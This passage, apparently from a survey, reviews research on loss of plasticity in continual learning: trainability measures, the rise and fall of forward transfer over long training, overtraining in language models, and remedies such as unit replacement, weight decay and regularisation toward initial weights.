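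In all their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lewandowski and colleagues found that the number of directions of curvature fell when plasticity did. Methods that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature. A deep network without activation functions kept its plasticity, which they take as a sign that the curvature introduced by nonlinear units is important. The evidence is mostly correlational, so both declines could have a common cause.

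*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) extends the idea, arguing that several earlier observations are aspects of a single collapse of the Hessian. It also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a cause.

### Predicting which networks can still learn

A measure that tracks a decline in one experiment may still be a poor guide to whether a particular network can learn a particular task. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested this directly. They define a network's trainability as its $k$-step gain, the share of its loss on a task that $k$ steps of training remove:

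$$\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta_0)}$$

A better start can lower the score, as it can with the immediate adaptation gain. A network that goes from 4.0 to 2.0 has a gain of 0.5, while one that goes from 1.0 to 0.6 has a gain of 0.4.

Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have a high feature rank and still be unable to learn. In one of their examples, a network with one hidden layer receives $n$ different inputs. It has a separate feature for each of $n-2$ inputs but no response to the other two, and its output weights are all zero. The task is to output 1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other, and 0 for everything else. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98, close to the maximum. But the network makes errors only on the two inputs that no unit responds to, so every gradient is zero and it never improves. A wide enough network with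 random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all the loss in one step.

Wang and colleagues say the example is artificial, but the reason for the failure applies more generally. Feature rank is computed without the labels, so it cannot show whether the missing directions are the ones the task needs.

Their alternative, optimization readiness, uses the gradient on the new task. Let $g$ be the gradient on all the task's data and $\hat{g}$ the gradient on a random mini-batch. Readiness is the product of two quantities, the strength of the gradient and its reliability:

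$$S = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{L} \qquad R = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2}$$

$R$ is 1 if all mini-batches agree and close to 0 if their gradients are mostly noise. If $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathcal{G}^{(1)} \ge \alpha S\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\beta}{2R}\right)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\alpha = R/\beta$, where it equals $SR/2\beta$. Greater readiness therefore guarantees a larger gain from one well-chosen step, provided that $\beta$ stays the same. But $\beta$ may increase, since growing weights can make the loss more sharply curved.

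Wang and colleagues then saved networks at many points during long training on permuted digits and on Dohare and colleagues' bit-flipping problem. For every pair of saved networks, they checked whether each measure identified the one with the larger gain, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Measure | Flipping bits, 1 step | Flipping bits, 100 steps | Permuted digits, 1 step | Permuted digits, 100 steps |
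|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Hessian rank | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

On permuted digits, the network with more active units usually learned less, so the share of active units was worse than guessing as a predictor of which network would learn more. Feature rank was a fairly good predictor there, despite the counterexample, but a much weaker one on the other problem.

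Readiness has an unfair advantage as an explanation of slow learning because it measures the gradient that training is about to use. It can show that a network will learn slowly, but not why. In another test, on permuted pictures of clothing, readiness ranked 97.1% of pairs correctly, and the squared length of the gradient alone ranked 96.5% correctly. Most of the improvement over older measures therefore seems to come from using the new task's labels rather than from the particular formula.

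### A joint account of forgetting and plasticity loss

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (September 2026), Ren, Deng and colleagues derive both problems in language models from one quantity, the change in the model's confidence in one token after a training step on another. To first order, this change is the learning rate times the inner product of the two tokens' gradients. GEM uses the same kind of inner product to detect conflicts between tasks. If the inner product is negative, the step causes some forgetting, either through a few strong conflicts or many weak ones that add up.

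The inner product depends on the readout, the final layer that turns the model's features into a score for every token, because all the earlier layers learn through it. If $\pi$ is the model's predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, the error signal is $g = e_y - \pi$, and the earlier layers receive $W^\top g$, where $W$ is the readout's weight matrix. When the model is almost certain of token B but the correct token is A, the earlier layers receive about $w_A - w_B$, the difference between the two tokens' rows in $W$. If training on other text has made those rows nearly equal, the earlier layers receive almost no signal, even though the error is large.

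Ren and colleagues measure this transmission for a task $\mathcal{D}$ as

$$R_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\lVert W^\top g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right]$$

They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text from PubMed. Transmission gradually fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and later versions of the models learned those tasks more slowly. Neither happened for PubMed text. Restoring the original readout before training on the new task recovered part of the lost speed. Across models, tasks and stages of training, the recovery was larger where transmission had fallen more (rank correlation 0.83). The results were nearly the same with and without a penalty on large weights, so shrinking weights do not seem to be the cause.

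The experiments show less clearly whether this is loss of plasticity or forgetting. The models had been pretrained before they saw the PubMed text, and probably knew a good deal about mathematics and programming. Forgetting some of it would make them learn those tasks more slowly even if their general ability to learn was intact. Restoring the original readout would help in that case too, because it would bring back some of the old knowledge. The lack of any decline on PubMed text fits both explanations.

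Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each. The readout shifted towards whichever task the model was learning, as their account predicts. But the later tasks became only mildly harder to fit, and the effect was difficult to see in the training loss. Three tasks may be too few, since Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur in short sequences of tasks.

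## Why the gain is temporary: the rise and fall over long training

Forward transfer can appear after a single earlier task, while loss of plasticity may take dozens or hundreds of tasks to show. A network affected by both should do better on new tasks at first and worse later. Long experiments with image classifiers and language models have found this rise and fall, but the cause of the fall is less certain.

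### A gain that levels off and a cost that grows

Suppose that all tasks in a sequence are equally hard and that a fresh network reaches accuracy $F$ on any of them. After $n$ earlier tasks, a continually trained network's accuracy on the next one is

$$A(n) = F + G(n) - C(n)$$

where $G(n)$ is the gain from transfer and $C(n)$ is the cost of lost plasticity. The gain levels off because accuracy has an upper limit and because later tasks increasingly repeat what earlier ones have taught. The cost keeps growing if every task leaves behind, for example, a few more dead units or slightly larger weights.

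In an invented case, let the gain be $10(1 - e^{-n/5})$ and the cost $0.1n$, both in percentage points of accuracy.

| Earlier tasks | Transfer gain | Plasticity cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 |

The net benefit peaks at about 8 points near task 15 and is gone near task 100. More generally, let the gain be $g(1 - e^{-n/\tau})$ and the cost $cn$. The peak comes when one more task adds as much cost as gain, and the benefit reaches zero roughly when the cost equals the full gain:

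$$n_{\text{peak}} = \tau \ln\frac{g}{c\tau} \qquad n_{\text{zero}} \approx \frac{g}{c}$$

Performance on new tasks peaks at the onset and then starts to worsen. The onset is a poor guide to when a fresh network becomes the better choice. If the harm from each task were half as large, the onset would move only from task 15 to task 18, but the benefit over a fresh network would last until task 200 instead of task 100.

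Performance never rises if the performance lost per task exceeds the initial gain per task, $g/\tau$, which is 2 points here. A network whose performance declines from the start may therefore still be benefiting from transfer.

### Continual ImageNet

Dohare and colleagues designed Continual ImageNet so that new tasks would never run out or become harder on average. Each task is to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, and 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, a small convolutional network trains for 3,000 steps, or 250 passes through 1,200 images, and then classifies 200 test images. Before the next task, the experimenters reset the final layer's weights to zero and keep the other weights. The network has no earlier training when it starts the first task, so its average accuracy on that task is a baseline for the later ones.

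Dohare and colleagues ran 2,000 tasks 30 times, each with a different random sequence. The result depended on the step size. At 0.01, the largest they report in detail, accuracy was best on the first two tasks and then fell, eventually below that of a linear network. At 0.001 and 0.0001, it rose over the early tasks before falling, and ended only slightly above the linear network. Overall, accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. They saw the same rise and fall with many other architectures and optimisers, and on permuted digits.

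The gain-minus-cost account can explain the missing rise at the largest step size if larger steps damage plasticity faster. A simpler possibility is that 3,000 steps at a small step size are too few to train a fresh network fully, so the next few tasks complete its training. Almost any earlier training would then produce a rise, whatever the network had learned from it.

The pairs are random, so harder tasks cannot explain the fall. Later tasks should even have been slightly easier, because 2,000 pairs use each of the 1,000 classes four times on average, so most of the classes in later tasks had appeared before. When Dohare and colleagues trained the network on the same sequences of pairs with a penalty on large weights, it kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks, so the earlier tasks had evidently not stopped being useful. The curve with the penalty is probably the closest these experiments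 come to showing the transfer gain with most of the loss of plasticity removed.

Their experiment with a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes gives a more direct comparison with fresh networks. The continually trained network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch until there were about 40 classes, but it ended 5% less accurate. Some of its early lead may be due to extra training, since by 40 classes it had made 1,600 passes through its data in eight stages, while the retrained network had made 200. But the extra training makes its later deficit more striking. The continually trained network was no less accurate on the last classes added than on the first, so the damage affected the whole classifier and not just the newest classes.

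### Language models trained on eight languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge used the Vietnamese probe described earlier to look for the same pattern in language models trained on eight languages in repeated cycles. A smaller area under the probe's loss curve means better learning.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights), for up to 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens. These counts exclude the embedding table, which stores a vector for each of about 152,000 tokens and brings the smallest model to 54 million parameters. The ratio of width to depth is nearly the same in all eight models, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers also restarted the optimiser at every change of language, so the statistics it keeps about past gradients cannot have caused the decline.

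All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle. The larger ones improved first, and the improvement grew with model size, from a 0.5% fall in the area for the model with 53 million parameters to more than 1.5% for the one with 314 million. The decline began after the seventh cycle in the 83-million model and after the eighth in the 106-million one. Zyphra's *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, a summary by the researchers' employer, gives much the same explanation for the curve as the invented example. The model first benefits from transfer, but over many cycles the loss of plasticity "tends to overwhelm" that benefit.

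These effects are small. The area for Vietnamese differs by 12% between the 5-million and 27-million models, far more than any change over the cycles. The language a model trained on just before the probe affects the area about as much as the largest gain. In the three smallest models, the area was 1.7% to 2.0% higher after the least helpful language than after English, the most helpful. The main results avoid this problem because every probe in them follows Russian.

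#### The same languages in a constant mixture

Abrupt changes of language might have caused the decline, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on a shuffled mixture of all eight languages. They ran the Vietnamese probe after every 5 billion tokens. The area again eventually rose in all three models, later in the larger ones.

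The 27-million-parameter model became worse than at its first probe after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns. This suggests that abrupt changes speed up the decline, but the two runs have different baselines. The first probe came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture and after 40 billion in the cycles. If the model was still improving between those two points, the mixture run had a weaker baseline and so took longer to fall below it, which explains some of the delay.

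Dohare and colleagues saw a much more severe version of this on a single task, in which a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk over ground with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. Although the task stayed the same, the data changed, because a robot that learns by trial and error collects different experience as its behaviour changes. The language mixture is therefore better evidence that plasticity loss can happen even when the data doesn't change.

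#### No internal measure followed the decline

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked several possible signs of damage inside the models, but none matched the probe results across sizes. The average weight in the 53-million model grew steadily through the first seven cycles, while the model got better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, just after its learning had begun to get worse.

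They also counted dormant units, defined as units whose average activity is at most 1% of their layer's average. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model went dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in one layer of the 106-million model. But the 12-million model, which had the most severe decline of the three examined closely, had no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle.

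The results for attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, were also mixed. Heads that attended to only a few positions became more common in the 53-million model and less common in the 106-million one. Some of these changes look harmful, and several could together contribute to the decline. But for now, the only way to tell whether such a model has begun to lose plasticity is to train a copy on something new.

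### The onset law and how far to trust it

To find each model's onset more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added probes after Chinese and German, which prepare a model for Vietnamese about as well as Russian does. They averaged every three successive probes and took the lowest point of the smoothed curve. Then they fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

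$P$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and $T$ is the onset measured in task instances, each of which is 5 billion tokens of one language.

| Parameters | Measured onset (task instance) | Onset from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
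| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

Doubling the parameters multiplies the training time before plasticity loss begins by $2^{0.8269}$, or about 1.77. Under this law, a model with a billion parameters would reach the onset after 360 task instances, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters after about 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, larger models train on fewer tokens per parameter before the onset, from about 2,200 at 314 million parameters to 1,800 at a billion and 1,300 at 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays plasticity loss but that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to prevent it.

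Training runs already reach this range. Meta trained its open model Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, past the onset of roughly 10 trillion that the law would predict.

The forecast is very uncertain, however. The exponent's standard error is 0.10, and with only eight points its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so the onset might grow in proportion to model size, in which case larger models would not have diminishing returns. For a new model with a billion parameters, the 95% prediction interval for the onset is about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens.

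The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which matches the eight points almost as well as the power law and predicts 372 task instances at a billion parameters. A logarithmic curve fits somewhat worse and predicts 127. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its onset from the others, the power law had a typical error of 18 task instances, compared with 25 for the logarithmic curve and 31 for the straight line.

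The results for the two smallest models are also less informative than they seem. The probes came after the second, sixth and eighth languages of a cycle, so the first three-probe average is centered on task 6, the earliest onset the method could find. Both models have exactly that value, so they may have been declining from the start, in which case the true curve would be steeper.

The law predicts the lowest point of the curve, which is task 15 in the invented example, not task 100, so even a perfectly accurate law could not be used to decide when to replace a model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues divided the areas by that of a model trained on Vietnamese alone when they searched for the onset, but dividing a curve by a constant does not move its lowest point.

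### Over-trained language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study of larger models in support of their forecast. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that its developers had saved throughout pretraining. This fine-tuning trained the copies further on a smaller dataset to make them follow instructions.

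Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It scored about the same as the version trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and report that it begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens for this model. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

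The onset law gives 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger, so it is consistent with both results. But its prediction intervals are so wide that many other results would have been consistent with it too. It is also doubtful that the two studies measured the same thing.

#### Sensitivity and forgetting

Springer and colleagues explain overtraining by what they call progressive sensitivity. The longer a model has trained, the more a change of fixed size to its weights damages what it has learned. They showed this by adding random noise to the weights of small models. With noise of a given size, the loss on general web text first fell as pretraining got longer, because the model was improving, and later rose, because the damage grew faster than the model improved.

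They also derived this curve for a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, strongest first. If the $n$-th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, learning it changes the loss after adding noise by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

where $d$ is the network's width and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. The term $\sigma_n^2$ is the improvement from the new feature, and $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ is the extra damage that noise can now do. The improvement is larger for strong features and the damage is larger for weak ones. Suppose that $2d\gamma^2 = 1$. A feature of strength 3 then gives $3 - 9 = -6$, a large improvement, and one of strength 0.5 gives $0.5 - 0.25 = +0.25$, a small loss. As in the invented example, there is a shrinking gain and a cost that outlasts it.

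This harm is to old knowledge, however, rather than to plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Springer and colleagues measured both in small models pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They fine-tuned a model with 30 million parameters on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate for each. Longer pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's loss on general web text for four of the datasets, but worsened its loss on the new task for only two, both classification tasks. They therefore found mostly increased forgetting, with some evidence of lost plasticity.

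A follow-up study that includes Springer among its authors treats the problem as forgetting throughout. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the old loss when fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the move. A model in a sharply curved region forgets more even if it moves no further. They then compared models that had learned a new task equally well. After fine-tuning on computer code to the same loss, an ordinary model with 60 million parameters had lost 0.5 on its pretraining data, and one trained to stay in flatter regions had lost only 0.1. Since both had learned the code equally well, the difference must be in forgetting.

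#### Token count or learning rate

Other researchers question whether long training is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so copies of a model saved at different times can differ in learning rate as well as in length of training. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their OLMo results. To avoid the problem, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch for *EvoLM*, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

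Their results partly support Springer and colleagues. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 20 to 320 billion tokens, trained them further on mathematical text and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. Accuracy, judged by the most common of 16 answers to each problem, rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens of pretraining to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. On other kinds of reasoning, two of the scores based on 16 attempts fell by 0.8 to 2.3 points between 160 and 320 billion tokens, while accuracy with a single attempt stayed level or rose. So longer pretraining did not make these models worse at learning mathematics, but it seems to have made them slightly worse at some other reasoning, at less than a tenth of the training at which OLMo-1B's results began to fall.

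Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to the falling learning rate. Large steps overshoot where the loss is sharply curved, so lowering the learning rate lets the model settle in sharper regions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and its sharpness stayed steady during that time. When the rate began to fall, both its sharpness and its forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

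*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion by varying the schedule directly. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the learning rate constant throughout pretraining gave a higher loss than lowering it. After fine-tuning, however, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than the best of the models whose rate was lowered.

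The learning-rate schedule cannot fully explain overtraining, since the small models of Springer and colleagues all finished with a learning rate of zero and still got worse after fine-tuning as pretraining grew longer. *The Butterfly Effect*, a 2025 study of how small disturbances change the course of training, adds some independent support. It reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when it is fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

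Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues never lowered the learning rate after its brief warm-up at the start of each language, so the decline they saw must have a different cause from the one Rofin and colleagues propose. Rofin and colleagues even describe over-trained models as more plastic, because they learn new features readily and lose old ones. The similarity between the two figures, 1.8 and 2.5 trillion tokens, is therefore weak support for the onset law, since a billion-parameter model could develop both problems at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

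### Lost knowledge or lost plasticity

The gain-minus-cost formula can describe any rise and fall, so a good fit does not confirm it. In the invented example, the net benefit after 50 tasks is 5 points because a gain of 10 comes with a cost of 5. The accuracy would be the same if the network had kept its plasticity but forgotten half of what made the gain possible. For language models, such forgetting would mean that features that suit only the eight training languages gradually replaced general features that help with Vietnamese during later cycles.

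Two results suggest that ordinary forgetting is not the whole explanation. The CIFAR-100 network fell behind a fresh one while still training on all its old images, and the language models declined while training on a constant mixture that always included every language. Gradual specialisation remains possible, because a network can fit all its old data and still lose features that only a new task would need. The following tests could separate the explanations.

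| Test | If the network has lost useful knowledge | If the network has lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with a fresh network on the same probe | Its lead shrinks towards zero | It can end up behind |
| Probe it with random labels | Little change over training | Worse over training |
| Give it new, untrained parts before the probe | Little recovery | Faster learning |
| Split the probe's loss curve into start and descent | Higher loss at the start | Slower descent from the same loss |

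A network that has only lost its earlier knowledge should learn a new task about as well as a fresh network, which never had any. If it does worse, its earlier training must have left it in a state that hinders learning. It could have lost plasticity, or its old solution could be a misleading starting point that steers learning away from the new one. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) makes this comparison in very small language models that switch between languages. One model learned about as well as a fresh one after the first switch, but its score was about 0.08 worse than a fresh model's by the third cycle. Another, with 1.2 million parameters outside the embeddings, learned the new language better than a fresh model in all five runs. The paper leaves the question open for large networks.

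Random labels remove most of the value of earlier knowledge, because nothing a network has learned can help it guess them. *Local Redundancy* (2026) measures plasticity by how well a network can memorise such labels, and proves a lower bound on this measure that can be computed with a single gradient computation. If a language model's score stayed constant over 48 cycles while its Vietnamese got worse, lost knowledge would be a better explanation than lost plasticity. Earlier learning can still affect the score, since features that distinguish the inputs well also make arbitrary labels easier to memorise.

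New parts contain no old knowledge, unlike the original readout that Ren and colleagues put back, so they help test whether lost knowledge explains the difficulty in learning. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) added untrained attention heads to a language model that could no longer learn a certain skill after long training on other data. With a pair of new heads, the model learned the skill about 15% of the time, within 200 to 500 steps. Doubling the strength of the training signal without new heads failed in all three attempts. The numbers are very small, but lost knowledge would not explain why untrained heads helped.

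The area under the loss curve that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report combines the starting loss with the speed of the descent. Separating the two would need no new training for the Vietnamese probes, because they recorded the loss throughout each one. One could measure speed by counting the steps each copy needs to get from one fixed loss to a lower one, starting from a level that every copy passes through. If that number stayed the same from cycle to cycle while the starting loss rose, the models would have become worse prepared for Vietnamese but no worse at learning it.

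## Ways to keep the gain and the ability to learn

The surest way to restore a network's ability to learn is to give it new random weights. This full reset also erases what the network learned from earlier tasks, leaving a fresh network whose forward transfer is zero by definition. Ordinary training keeps the early gain but does nothing to stop the later decline. Other remedies try to restore the ability to learn while erasing less of what the network has learned.

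The tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ shows why it is hard to restore the ability to learn without losing what was learned. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, its output is correct, but the steepest curvature of its loss is about 100, so only very small learning rates are safe. Halving both weights lowers that curvature to about 25, so the learning rate can safely be four times as high. But it also lowers the output from 1 to 0.25, which erases most of what the network had learned. Setting $a = b = 1$ would lower the curvature to 2 and leave the output unchanged. A good remedy would find changes like this in a network with millions of weights.

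### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, is ordinary training plus a steady replacement of hidden units. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow \eta\, u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output, $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.3 at that step. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its score fades towards zero. Each training step then goes as follows:

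1. Update the weights by gradient descent.
2. Update every hidden unit's age and score.
3. In each layer, count the mature units, those older than a set number of updates. Multiply that count by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, replace the mature unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the total.

The replacement unit has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the output. Its score also starts at zero, so without the age limit it would be the next unit replaced.

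In the experiment with a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so about one unit in that layer was replaced every 200 updates. Over the whole run of about a million updates, even this low rate produced more than 5,000 replacements in the layer, ten times its number of units.

Continual backpropagation eliminated this network's decline and reached 76.1% on all 100 classes. Dohare and colleagues compared the network with a fresh one at every stage, so this is some of the best evidence that a remedy can keep the early gain without the late loss. But all the old images remained available for training, so the experiment did not test whether the gain survives without them. On Continual ImageNet, the method stayed accurate over 5,000 tasks and did better than the other remedies they tried.

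By the end of a task in Continual ImageNet, the score depends only on that task. With $\eta = 0.99$, a contribution has only 5% of its original influence after 300 updates, and each task lasts 3,000. A unit that was useful earlier and will be useful again therefore looks the same as a useless one. These tests may not expose this weakness, because tasks built from photographs of objects probably all need the same general features, but it could hurt performance if skills go unused for a long time.

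Very long runs may reveal other problems. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents for 400 million steps and found that methods that reset a unit either completely or not at all became unstable late in training. Its own method, which resets units partially, avoided this instability.

### Shrinking the weights

L2 regularisation adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay subtracts a small fixed fraction of each weight at every step. The two are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, which rescales the gradient of the penalty along with the rest of the gradient.

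How much of an old solution to keep depends on the next task. The table gives the squared distance from the new solution at the start of the new task, under the quadratic model. As before, $r$ is the similarity of the old and new solutions.

| Share of the old solution kept | Distance at r = 0.8 | Distance at r = 0.3 | Distance at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
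| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| None (full reset) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A strength that suits closely related tasks leaves too much in place for unrelated ones, but changing it to suit unrelated tasks loses most of the gain on related ones. The model has no loss of plasticity, so these numbers cover only how the choice of strength affects transfer.

Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for their warm-started networks, multiplies the weights by a positive number below 1 and adds random noise. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights equally shrinks all the outputs in proportion, so the network becomes less confident but still picks the same class. The noise can change the network's answers, but it can also revive dead units and make duplicate units differ again.

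In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2025) rescale a network's weights without adding noise, to avoid losing learned information. They proved that the method limits the size of the weights and balances it between layers. The method also improved image classifiers in warm-start and continual training.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component that gradient descent lacks, but their evidence is mixed. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet it kept their network improving on Continual ImageNet. However, their CIFAR-100 network fell behind even though it already had weight decay, and adding noise reduced its decline. Shrinking the weights too much can also be harmful. In the experiment with the simulated ant, L2 regularisation limited the collapse but left the weights so small that the ant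 did not settle into a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularisation kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

### Stronger weight decay in language models

Developers of language models usually set weight decay to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and commonsense reasoning.

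For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In the OLMo-2 run with 30 billion tokens, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 4% of its initial value at this setting, compared with about 73% at the default.

With 140 tokens per weight, the best setting was 0.3. Here the stronger decay made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning:

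| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Accuracy on general tests before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% |

Both models with stronger weight decay in pretraining still did noticeably better than the default one after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, even when the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. A developer who chose the pretraining setting by pretraining loss alone would have picked the worst of the three for later learning.

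Han, Bordt and colleagues call the improvement plasticity, but part of it may be transfer. Linear probes for the topic and sentiment of a text were more accurate on models trained with stronger weight decay, so those models may have started fine-tuning with more useful features. Final accuracy can't distinguish this better start from a greater ability to change. The experiment also has only one change of task and no comparison with a fresh network trained on the fine-tuning data. It provides little evidence about the early gain over a sequence of tasks, and none about whether stronger decay would postpone the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found over many cycles of languages.

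### Pulling weights back to their initial values

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, change the target of the L2 penalty from zero to the network's own initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The penalty has the same form as elastic weight consolidation, but it preserves the state from which the network began to learn instead of what it learned. Suppose the current loss depends on one weight as $\frac{1}{2}q(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. The weight then settles a fraction

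$$\frac{q}{q + 2\lambda}$$

of the way from its initial value to the best one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight that matters a lot ($q = 1$) goes 98% of the way, one that matters little ($q = 0.01$) goes 33%, and one that does not matter returns to its initial value. The method is thus a gradual reset of whatever the current task does not need.

Initial values are a better target for the weights than zero because weights near zero can also learn slowly. In the tiny network, the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and vice versa. If both are 0.01, both gradients are tiny even though the output is almost entirely wrong.

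Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy tested the remedies on five image sequences of up to 500 tasks, with small networks. Ordinary L2 regularisation prevented the decline on permuted digits and Continual ImageNet. It helped much less on two sequences that required memorising random labels, and on one that alternated between tasks with five classes and tasks with one. Regenerative regularisation kept accuracy high on all five sequences, and did at least as well as continual backpropagation on four. Shrink-and-perturb reduced the decline on all five, but its accuracy was lower.

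A variant that pulled the weights towards newly drawn random values at every step did much worse. These values average to zero, so this amounts to ordinary L2 regularisation plus noise. The fixed starting point therefore seems important.

These experiments track accuracy from task to task but don't train a fresh network on the later tasks for comparison, so they give strong evidence about the late decline but weak evidence about the gain. On the tasks with random labels, a method also loses little by erasing old knowledge. Like the unit score, the penalty does not preserve weights that only earlier tasks used. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy leave the balance between plasticity and forgetting to future work.

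### One change before the next task

Other methods change the weights once, when new data arrive, and then train as usual. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2025) took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and reset the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero before fine-tuning. The best versions set these weights to the average of the pretrained weights, sometimes with a little noise added.

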